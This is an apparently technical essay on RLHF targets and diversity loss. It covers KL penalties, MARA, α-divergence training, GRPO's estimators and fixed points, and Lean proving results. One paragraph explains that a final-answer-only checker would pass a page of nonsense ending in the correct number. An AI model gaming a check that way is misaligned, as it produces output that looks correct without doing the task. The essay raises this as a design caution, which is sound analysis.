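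| Synthesis allowed | Minimum score | REINVENT | With MARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reaction | 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 |
| Any reaction | 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| Amide couplings only | 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 |
| Amide couplings only | 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 |

The gains are about 4% at the lower score and 11 to 12% at the higher one. MARA also needed fewer evaluations to find the first 100 molecules, for example 3,654 instead of 4,114 in the second row. Measures of structural variety were about the same for both methods. These figures are for one value of sigma, REINVENT's weight on the reward. At twice that value, MARA had the lower yield in three of four comparisons, and at four times it had the higher yield in all four. MARA's advantage in chemistry is therefore modest and depends on the settings.

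GX-Chen and colleagues' project page describes MARA as a change that improves diversity with no loss in quality. Their results are roughly consistent with that, but a policy that fit the target exactly could be much worse. MARA cancels the reference model's influence on every response above the threshold. If an automatic check reads only the final answer, a page of nonsense followed by the right number passes. There are vastly more such pages than sensible solutions, so a policy that matched the target would write almost nothing but nonsense. Training doesn't produce that policy because it starts from the reference model and rarely samples nonsense. Preference matching without a threshold had the same weakness and did produce unreadable text, so it seems unwise to train for very long on this target without a check on fluency.

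*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) edits the reward differently, dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward. Rewards of 1 and 0.5 then give odds of 2 to 1. The KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse and only sets how far the result leans towards the reference model. Without the penalty, doubling all rewards leaves this target unchanged, but adding 10 to all of them makes the outcomes nearly equally likely. The target implied by KL-regularised RLHF changes when rewards are doubled but not when a constant is added to all of them. Proportional rewards are therefore a bad match for scores learned from comparisons, because the zero point of those scores is arbitrary.

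### Comparing the designs

The three-response example shows how far apart the designs are, even with the same reference model and rewards:

| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied target, β = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Condition that half of the responses are C | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Filtered model, reward of at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Preference matching | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
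| Mode anchoring, τ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

They also ask for different inputs and react differently when the reference model or the reward scale changes:

| Target | The designer states | Left to estimate | Stays fixed if the reference model changes | Stays fixed if the reward scale changes | Possible check on samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied target | Reward, reference model, β | Nothing, but a forecast needs samples | The factor by which the reward changes the odds | Odds between equally rewarded responses | Odds of pairs of responses |
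| Conditions on averages | Features and their averages | One tilt per condition | The stated averages | Everything, as there is no reward | Share of texts with each feature |
| Filtered model | A yes-or-no check | Nothing | A pass rate of 100% | Everything, if the threshold moves too | Pass rate, and odds between passing responses |
| Preference matching | That proportions should follow preferences | Reward on its original scale | All proportions, in the version without a threshold | Only the ranking | Model's odds against people's choices |
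| Mode anchoring | Reward, τ, β | An anchor for each batch | Equality among good responses | The same, if τ moves too | Share of good responses, and their relative odds |

The main practical advantage of an explicit target, shown in the last column, is that anyone can check it by counting. If the designer asked for half of the biographies to be about women and the model produces 36%, the shortfall is obvious. An implied target makes equally definite predictions, but someone has to calculate them before comparing them with the model's output. The drawback of an explicit target is that attention goes only to the stated property. A model can meet a condition on the share of women while its biographies of women become shorter or less accurate, unless the designer also specified a feature for length or accuracy.

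### Whether a distribution is wanted at all

All of these designs assume that the proportions among a model's responses matter. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that they may be the main thing to understand about RLHF. A pretrained language model predicts text, and one can condition its predictions on a further fact, such as that readers rate the text highly. The paper's RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that feedback training does roughly this, extracting a conditional distribution from the predictive model. On this view, the variety of the responses reflects which ones are plausible under the predictive model given the condition, and a policy that always gives the top-scoring response loses that information.

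The Bayesian reading of the implied target gives the hypothesis limited support, because it describes the optimum, which a real training run may not reach. The support is weaker for reasoning models trained without a KL penalty, since their objective doesn't favour any particular mix of the best responses. The hypothesis might still hold for these models, but showing this would require evidence from their behaviour.

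The opposing view, raised in comments on the blog version of Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian argument, is that a person who asks a question wants the best answer, so training should find that answer and make the model give it. On this view, if diversity matters, the reward should include it. The argument is strong for a single question to a single model. In the three-response example, the target at β = 0.5 has an average reward of 0.41, whereas always answering C would earn 1.

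Preference matching has a similar drawback. If 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, and the model can't tell which users are which, always giving A satisfies 70% of them. Giving A 70% of the time satisfies only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Xiao and colleagues accordingly ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

One reply is that the best-scoring answer may not be the best answer. When C was worth nothing, always choosing C earned nothing, while the target at β = 0.5 still earned 0.19. This is a reason not to trust the reward too far, but it doesn't show that the mixture has any value of its own, and a better reward model would weaken the argument.

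A stronger reply is that the usual reward scores one response at a time, so it can't express a target for the share of biographies that are about women. Suppose the score is minus the squared difference between that share and one half. With one biography at a time, the share is always 0 or 1, and every policy scores −0.25. If ten biographies are scored together, a model that writes only about men still scores −0.25, but one that writes about women half the time scores −0.025 on average. So a reward can include diversity if it scores several responses together, but the designer has then stated a target distribution in the form of a score.

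For other kinds of diversity, a group reward also needs a way to tell whether two responses really differ. GX-Chen and colleagues note that methods that reward diversity directly usually rely on an outside model for this. Mode anchoring doesn't need one because it treats every string as a separate answer, which has the drawbacks described above.

Whether to state a target explicitly probably depends, in most cases, on how people will use the output. In a search for new drugs, 10,000 copies of the best molecule count as one discovery. *MaD-RL* points out that the diversity and bias of generated text also matter when it is used to train another model, because they affect what that model learns. Proportions matter in such cases because people pool many samples. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know whether customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy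 meat dish. The chain could also pool samples, or it could ask once and get a single good answer that states the percentages.

The two positions can also both apply within one response. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) separates what a text is about from how well the model writes it. The method keeps the pretrained model's varied distribution over meanings and lets further training change only the response given a meaning. In its experiments, this largely prevented the loss of variety, which otherwise could get worse as models grew. For example, few readers want the writing quality of a short story to be sampled at random, but anyone who asks for ten stories will notice if they all have the same plot.

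## Fitting the model to the target, and why diversity is lost

Training can produce a model quite different from its target distribution, whether that target is implied or explicit. Khalifa and colleagues set a target in which half of the generated biographies were about women, but 36% of the trained model's were. Dymetman attributes such misses to two gaps. The model-class gap is the distance between the target and the best policy the network can represent. The optimisation gap is the further distance between that best policy and the one training finds.

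A model-class gap can arise even for a simple target, because a language model has to write one token at a time. Under the filtered model, the probability of the next token is

π_ref(token | prefix) · P(pass | prefix and token) / P(pass | prefix),

where P(pass | …) is the chance that the reference model's continuation from that point will pass the check. A network that matches the filtered model on mathematical proofs must therefore know, at every token, how likely each possible next step is to lead to a valid proof. Dymetman cites results showing that, for some models and some simple checks, no token-by-token model can match the filtered model exactly. Writing the same valid proof every time needs none of this knowledge, since the network only has to memorise one sequence. Collapsed policies are therefore easy to represent, and varied ones can be very hard.

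### What each divergence penalises

Suppose a policy reproduces part of the target distribution in the right proportions and never produces the rest. If the part it keeps has probability s under the target, the reverse KL to the target is −log s. This is 0.69 nats when the policy loses half of the target's probability and only 4.6 nats when it loses 99%, while the forward KL is infinite in both cases. If the policy instead produces responses from the other half once in a million samples, the forward KL is 6.2 nats and the reverse KL is still 0.69.

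The objective J multiplies the reverse KL by β. At β = 0.001, dropping 99% of the good responses lowers J by only 0.0046, so dropping them raises J overall if it improves accuracy by half a percentage point. Only a policy that can't represent the target has to trade accuracy against variety, and a small β favours accuracy.

Dymetman illustrates this with five possible responses, of which the first three pass:

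| Distribution | Probabilities | Pass rate | Total variation distance from filtered model | KL from reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Varied policy | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Lopsided policy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.54 | 1.22 |

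If training could produce only the last two, the lopsided policy would have the higher J whenever β is below 0.05/(1.22 − 0.44), or about 0.064. The lopsided policy is much further from the filtered model but passes slightly more often.

Minimising the reverse KL to the filtered model directly can't avoid the problem, because the filtered model gives failing responses zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite for any policy that gives them some. Every ordinary language model does, since the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero. The divergence is infinite whether a model fails once in a million responses or half the time, so it can't guide training. The forward KL averages only over passing responses and is finite in both cases.

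### An experiment with 27 sequences

Dymetman tested the argument on a problem small enough to compute exactly. The possible outputs are the 27 sequences of three tokens, where each token is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first token equals its last, so nine sequences pass. The reference model has random, mildly uneven probabilities and passes about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. When it chooses the third token it has no access to the first, so it can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on J at each of several tilts, summing over all 27 sequences so that sampling noise played no part:

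| Tilt λ | β | Probability of (0,0,0) | Other sequences | Entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 37% | Spread over about 19 sequences | 2.52 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 63% | (1,1,1) 20%, (2,2,2) 14% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 97% | (0,2,0) 1.7%, (0,1,0) 0.5% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99.6% | | 0.04 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At λ = 5, three sequences have 97% of the policy's probability, and at λ = 10, one sequence has 97%. Eight random reference models gave the same general pattern.

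Some bigram policies fit the filtered model much more closely than the trained policy does. At large λ the trained policy is at a total variation distance of 0.67 from the filtered model, while a direct search found a bigram policy at 0.37. The forward KL is 6.3 nats for the trained policy and 1.0 for the bigram policy that minimises it. But that bigram policy passes only 39% of the time, hardly more often than the reference model and much less often than the trained policy.

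The model-class gap, which Dymetman presents as the cause of the collapse, seems to explain only part of it. A bigram policy that always passes can produce at most three different sequences, because the middle token has to determine both the first token and the last. The gap explains this limit, but not the further collapse from three sequences to one. Together, (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) have about 51% of the filtered model's probability, while (0,0,0) alone has about 33%. A policy that mixes the three in their reference proportions always passes, and its KL from the reference model is about 0.4 nats lower than that of a policy that always produces (0,0,0). The mixture therefore has a higher J than the single-sequence policy at every β, and a bigram model can represent it, but gradient ascent did not end there.

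Another of Dymetman's results supports this reading. When he let the third token depend on both earlier ones, the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient ascent from the reference model still led to collapse at large λ. Starting from the solution at a moderate λ substantially reduced the collapse. He gives no figures for these runs and doesn't pursue the question further.

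### How gradient ascent loses a good response

The collapse without a model-class gap has a fairly simple explanation. Let the policy be a table with one free score per response, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The gradient of the pass rate μ with respect to the score of a correct response y is

π(y) · (1 − μ).

A correct response that is already common therefore gains score faster than a rare one, even though both earn the same reward.

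Suppose a common correct solution starts at 9%, a rare one at 1% and a single wrong answer at 90%. Following this gradient in small steps until the pass rate reaches 99% reduces the rare solution's share of the correct responses from 10% to about 0.4%. This happens even though both correct solutions earn the same reward and the table could have represented any mix of them.

With a KL penalty, the objective has a single best policy, and at a small β that policy keeps the ratio at 9:1. But the penalty's pull on each score is proportional to β and to the response's current probability, so it is very weak for a response that training has made rare. A run can easily stop long before the ratio recovers. Starting with a moderate λ helps because the policy stops giving most of its wrong answers while the penalty is still strong enough to preserve the proportions. When λ then rises, 1 − μ is already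 small, so further training distorts the proportions less.

### Distributional policy gradients

Another way to keep the rare solutions is to train on a divergence that penalises losing them. For a target q, the forward KL is

KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(y) log q(y) − Σ q(y) log π(y).

Only the last sum depends on the policy, so minimising the forward KL means raising the average log-probability of responses drawn from the target. This would be ordinary supervised training if those responses were available. For the filtered model, rejection sampling fine-tuning gets them by sampling from the reference model and discarding the failures. It discards most samples when the prompt is hard, and a network trained on a fixed pool of responses can overfit to them.

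A distributional policy gradient uses samples from the current policy instead, which passes more and more often as training goes on, and corrects for the difference with importance weights. This is how Khalifa and colleagues trained towards their explicit targets. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply it to verifiable rewards. For the filtered model, each step goes as follows:

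1. Sample n responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Give each response its weight before normalisation, P(y), which is π_ref(y) if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. Estimate the normalising constant Z as the average of P(y)/π(y) over the samples. Its true value is the reference model's pass rate on that prompt.
4. Calculate the importance weight w(y) = P(y)/(Z · π(y)), an estimate of the response's target probability divided by its policy probability.
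5. Move the parameters in the direction of the average of (w(y) − 1) · ∇ log π(y), which raises the probability of responses with weights above 1 and lowers the others.

Subtracting 1 doesn't change the average update, but it reduces the noise. In the three-response example with a threshold of 0.5, B and C pass. Suppose training has already made C too rare:

| Response | Filtered model | Current policy | Importance weight w | w − 1 |
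|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.02 | 8.3 | +7.3 |

A yes-or-no reward would treat B and C alike. Here the update strongly favours C, because the policy produces it too seldom.

The method depends on estimates that can be poor. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated Z from only four responses per problem, though using 128 samples from the reference model instead brought no clear improvement. Still, when Z is estimated from the same four responses that are being weighted, rarity affects the weights only if at least two of them pass. If only one passes, it gets a weight of exactly 4, however common or rare it is.

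Neglected responses can also receive very large weights, which makes training unstable. To limit this, Khalifa and colleagues sampled from an older copy of the policy and replaced the copy only when the new policy seemed closer to the target. Kruszewski and colleagues instead capped the size of each response's contribution, which avoided storing an extra model.

### Between forward and reverse KL

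The α-divergences are a family of measures that connect the two KL divergences. For α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π, q) = (1 − Σ π(y)^α · q(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

This divergence approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. For every α below 1, it is finite for the filtered model, even if the policy still makes errors.

In the training step, w − 1 becomes w^(1−α) − 1, apart from a constant factor. At α = 0.5, the weights of 0.95 and 8.3 in the table become 0.97 and 2.9, so the update still favours C, but less strongly. At α = 0.999, both weights are about 1 and A's weight is still 0, so the update is almost the same as it would be with the yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty.

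Kruszewski and colleagues show the effect on a three-response problem whose target is (0.5, 0, 0.5):

| Policy | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.1 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.3 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.6 |

Near α = 0, the even policy is closest to the target, although it fails a third of the time. Near α = 1, it is by far the furthest, and the two policies that fail 10% of the time are almost equally close, although one of them almost never produces one of the correct responses. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into a term for the failure rate and a term for the mix of correct responses. As α approaches 1, the failure term grows roughly as (1 − μ)/(1 − α) and becomes much larger than the other.

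### Theorem proving in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. Variety among attempted proofs is valuable because a user can generate many and needs only one that works. Kruszewski and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. They used about 10,000 solvable problems, kept 200 of them for testing, and trained each model for 200 steps with 512 responses per step.

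They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. Pass@1 measures accuracy, and pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve given 256 tries. The baselines include four reinforcement learning algorithms run without a KL penalty (GRPO, RLOO, ReMax and GPG), and GRPO run with β = 0.1. Two other baselines try to preserve diversity directly. One gives larger rewards for unlikely correct proofs, and the other trains on pass@k itself.

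| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| RLOO, β = 0 | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| ReMax, β = 0 | 69.6% | 84.5% |
| GPG, β = 0 | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Extra reward for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% |
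| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty gained almost 15 points of accuracy but solved 11 fewer of the 200 test problems than the original model when both had 256 attempts at each. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. In the α-divergence runs, raising α fairly steadily increases accuracy and reduces coverage, so α can be used to control the trade-off.

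The gain over the best alternatives is smaller. At α = 0.25 the model solved 177 problems, against 174 for penalised GRPO and 173 before training. The extra reward for unlikely proofs gave about the same result as α = 0.9. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model. The results therefore support using α to balance accuracy and coverage more strongly than they support the claim that this method preserves variety better than every alternative.

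The penalised GRPO run also shows how far a model can stay from its implied target. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of passing by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Under this target, a problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts would have a pass rate of about 96%. The trained model's average pass rate was 60.7%. Some of the shortfall may come from testing on new problems, but much of it probably reflects limited training. The run kept its coverage, but that isn't evidence that its target is easy to reach.

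Dymetman, a co-author of the Lean study, cites *The Choice of Divergence* (Li and colleagues, 2025) as independent support. By his account, Li and colleagues identify the reverse KL as a primary cause of lost diversity, and find that using the forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL, significantly improves both pass@1 and pass@k. In the Lean results, by contrast, a higher pass@256 mostly came with a lower pass@1.

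### Whether the target or the fit is to blame

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the filtered model is a sound target and that the "true source of diversity loss" is the divergence used to approximate it with a limited network. Dymetman's argument about small β supports this view. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead, in a preprint, that the implied target itself often has little diversity, even with unlimited compute and perfect optimisation. They describe the best solution under common settings as often "by construction unimodal", meaning that some high-reward responses do not get a high probability.

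In the ICLR 2026 abstract of the same paper, GX-Chen and colleagues write that common settings tend to give targets "whose mass concentrates on a single high-reward region". This newer wording allows some variety, since a region can contain many responses. Their claim that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used" is stronger than the argument supports. Any algorithm that reaches a concentrated target will collapse, but an algorithm can also stop before it gets there, or collapse when its target is varied.

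GX-Chen and colleagues also dispute the usual claim that reverse KL settles on one peak. When they fitted a single bell curve to a two-peaked distribution, reverse KL put the curve on one peak, while forward KL spread it over both. When they fitted a flexible table of probabilities instead, both divergences recovered both peaks. The choice of divergence therefore affects the best available fit only if the model class is too restricted to contain the target. This is consistent with Dymetman, who assumes such a restriction, but it doesn't show that a large language model is flexible enough to avoid it.

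The two explanations apply to different rewards. With unequal rewards and a small β, GX-Chen and colleagues are right. If ten solutions are equally likely under the reference model and the best one's reward is 0.01 higher than each of the others', the target at β = 0.001 gives the best one 99.96% of the probability. A better optimiser or a different divergence would only bring the model closer to that result. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives every response some probability. It does, but each of the other nine solutions here gets only about 0.005%, which is too little to prevent collapse in practice.

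When all correct responses get the same reward, the target keeps the reference model's mix of them at every β, so it is concentrated only if that mix already was. If the reference model then produces many different correct proofs and the trained model produces one, the diversity was lost in fitting the model to the target. If the rewards were yes-or-no, the results that Dymetman reports from Li and colleagues also suggest this. GX-Chen and colleagues' own formula for a forward KL penalty also leaves the mix of equally rewarded responses unchanged, so switching to forward KL can't have made the target's mix more varied.

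GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 is probably also an example of poor fit, at least partly. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which suggests that some settled on 2. Both answers earned the same reward, so the target's ratio of 1s to 2s was the same in every run. The target can't put nearly all its probability on 1 and also nearly all of it on 2, so at least some of the runs must have missed it.

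Neither explanation, in its strict form, covers runs at β = 0, including four of the Lean baselines. Without a penalty, no mix of correct responses has a higher J than any other, so there is no single implied target that could explain the lost diversity or that the model could be fitted to. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward itself and treats the KL penalty as merely opposing it. In the calculation with 9% and 1%, the collapse comes from the path that gradient ascent takes.

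We can tell the explanations apart by comparing the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to the same correct responses. The responses should come from the reference model, because samples from a collapsed policy would miss the ones it has lost. Under the implied target, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for all equally rewarded responses to a prompt. In the calculation above, the target at a small β would give a log-ratio of about 2.3 for both correct solutions. After gradient ascent, the log-ratio is 2.4 for the common solution and −0.9 for the rare one, which is clear evidence of a poor fit.

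When rewards differ, reweighting the reference samples by exp(r/β) estimates how varied the target is. If one response has almost all of the weight, the target is already concentrated, and the designer needs a larger β or different rewards, such as those that mode anchoring produces. If the reweighted samples are varied but the trained model's outputs are not, the designer needs to change the training instead, by starting with a moderate λ, using a different divergence, or drawing more samples per prompt.

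We can't use this comparison to distinguish a model-class gap from an optimisation gap. That requires training the same network in another way and comparing J at the same β. If a warm start or supervised training on filtered samples reaches a higher J, the first run had not found the best available fit. Kruszewski and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a related test in which α rises gradually during training. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at the high α throughout, the path of training matters. If not, the limits of the network are the likelier cause.

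## When the training algorithm aims at a different target

Training towards the implied target requires following the gradient of J, the average reward minus β times the reverse KL. Many common training programs follow a different gradient, so some of them train towards a different target and others have no target.

### Two estimators and two places to put them

Training programs estimate the KL from the policy's own samples. Write ρ for the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. The two usual estimators are

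K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The average of ρ − 1 over samples from the policy is zero, so both estimators equal the reverse KL on average. Many programs use K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

Programs also differ in where they put the estimate. They can subtract it from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or add it to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates directly. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response appears, and the true gradient has a term for each effect:

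∇KL = E[∇K] + E[K · ∇ log π].

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. So an estimator with the correct average can still move the policy in the wrong direction.

The earlier two-response example shows how much this matters. The reference model gives A and B 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The last column is the slope of the penalty as the log odds of A rise, so a positive number pushes the policy back towards an even split:

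| Estimator and place | Average gradient of the penalty | Slope in the example |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | E[−log ρ · ∇ log π] = ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 0.045 |
| K1 in the loss | E[∇ log π] = 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | E[(ρ − log ρ) · ∇ log π] = ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π) | −0.44 |
| K3 in the loss | −E[ρ · ∇ log π] = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 0.49 |

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) derive these gradients in *A Comedy of Estimators* and point out that only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. K1 in the loss applies no penalty, though it adds noise. K3 in the reward penalises the reverse KL but rewards the forward KL. The forward KL has no upper limit, so a policy can raise this objective indefinitely by giving ever lower probability to some response that the reference model can produce.

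K3 in the loss is the standard choice in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. For a one-token response, its gradient is exactly that of a forward KL penalty. For longer responses, it is the sum of the forward KL gradients for each next-token choice, each weighted by how often the policy writes the preceding prefix.

The rule about K1 in the reward covers only these four combinations. Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so the gradient is correct for K1 and K3. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that K2, half the square of log ρ, also has an unbiased gradient when used in the loss on the policy's own samples. This is exact for a single choice, but if the program squares each token's log-ratio separately, the gradient omits each token's effect on later divergence.

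*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects K3 in the loss by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. Differentiating this product gives both terms. Without the correction, a token that is much less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a huge weight when it is sampled, such as 50 for B in the example. According to the DeepSeek report, such updates are noisy and gradually degrade the samples.

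### Results on two language models

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used fresh samples from the current policy at every step.

With K1 in the loss, the Llama runs were unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. The Qwen runs were unstable at 1 and stable at 0.05, and the paper contradicts itself about 0.1. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as training without a penalty, as expected from a gradient that averages zero. K3 in the reward made both models collapse, partly or completely, at every coefficient. Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance caused the collapse, and the reversed push in the table could plausibly explain it.

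K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably, and K1 in the reward scored higher. The in-domain tests were two sets of mathematics problems, and the out-of-domain tests were college physics, chemistry and biology questions. The gains of K1 in the reward over K3 in the loss are relative improvements:

| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.2% | 19.1% |
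| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

In a shorter Qwen experiment at β = 0.1, using K1 or K3 in both the reward and the loss also beat using K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward alone did best on mathematics, and K3 in both did best on the science questions.

These results are good evidence against K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward. The two stable choices, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, are harder to compare because the same β gives penalties of different strengths. In the two-response example, K3 in the loss pushes the policy back about ten times as hard. Shah and colleagues also measured a lower forward KL from the reference model in the K3 run, and found that smaller coefficients gave better scores with both methods. Some of K1's advantage may therefore come from a weaker penalty. Comparing the two at equal drift from the reference model would help settle this.

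Large training runs often sample from a copy of the policy that is several updates old, and none of the four combinations then has the right gradient. Even so, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept such training stable on an arithmetic game with β = 0.005, while training without a penalty became unstable.

### The target of a forward KL penalty

If K3 in the loss acts as a forward KL penalty, the target formula has to change. For a single prompt, the objective is now

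Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so its derivative is the same for every response:

r(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ.

Solving for the policy gives the new target:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)).

The constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one and must exceed the highest reward. Multiplying the condition by π(y) and summing over responses shows that Λ is β plus the target's mean reward. For the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the two penalties give these targets:

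| β | Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reverse KL | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | Forward KL | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

At β = 0.5, the forward penalty gives more probability to the best response and less to B than the reverse penalty does. At β = 0.1, it gives far more to the worst response, because the probability of a bad response falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially in 1/β under the reverse penalty. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and whose rewards differ by 0.1, the odds at β = 0.001 are about 200 to 1 with the forward penalty and 10⁴³ to 1 with the reverse penalty.

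Two responses with equal rewards still keep their reference odds. For any other pair, the odds now depend on Λ, and therefore on every other response to the prompt, so the pair's rewards and reference probabilities are not enough to predict them.

With a yes-or-no reward, the condition becomes a quadratic equation. If the reference model passes with probability p, the target's pass rate is

μ = (1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βp)) / 2.

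With a forward KL penalty and β below 1, the target pass rate is at least 1 − β whenever the reference model's pass rate p is above zero. At β = 0.228, a prompt that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a target pass rate of 77%, compared with 7.5% under the reverse KL penalty.

### GRPO's fixed points

GRPO also changes the target by normalising rewards. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the target, but dividing by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ.

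For a yes-or-no reward, σ = √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is now the current policy's pass rate. The effective coefficient is 0.5β when half of the responses pass, 0.3β when 10% or 90% pass, and 0.1β when 1% or 99% pass. Very hard and nearly solved prompts therefore have the weakest penalty, and each prompt's coefficient changes as the policy learns.

Rescaling the reward no longer changes the balance, because the division cancels the scale factor. This helps when a learned reward has a wider spread on some prompts than on others. But the division also enlarges small, possibly meaningless differences when all the responses to a prompt score almost the same.

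Since σ depends on the policy, the target does too. Two papers therefore look for fixed points, policies that the next round of optimisation would leave unchanged. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse the penalty as GRPO implements it, treating each response as one choice. They find the forward-KL form derived above, although they call this direction "reverse". For large groups, the coefficient in that formula is βσ. Groups of two are a special case because the normalised rewards are 1 for the better response and −1 for the worse one. With a yes-or-no reward, this gives the quadratic formula again, without any division.

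Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, assumes a true reverse KL penalty instead. In each round, the policy moves to the optimum for the current σ:

new odds of passing = reference odds · exp(1/(βσ)).

Both analyses ignore GRPO's clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a probability. With β = 0.228 for every prompt, the two penalties lead to the following pass rates, with and without the division:

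| Reference model passes | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL, divided | Forward KL, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.5% | 77% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 45% | 77% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 80% | Almost 100% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | Almost 100% | 99% |

The reverse penalty with division barely restrains the policy here, because σ shrinks as the pass rate rises, which weakens the penalty and raises the pass rate further. At larger coefficients there can be several fixed points, and then the reward, the reference model and β don't determine the result on their own. At β = 1, a reference model that passes 10% of the time leads to a pass rate of about 45%, but if the policy got above about 97%, the same rule would take it to almost 100%.

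In the forward case with division, Vojnovic and Yun show that the pass rate at the fixed point is at least 1/(1 + β²) whenever the reference model can produce a correct response at all. With β = 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's TRL library in early 2025, this minimum is 99.8%, so the reference model's pass rate barely affects the result.

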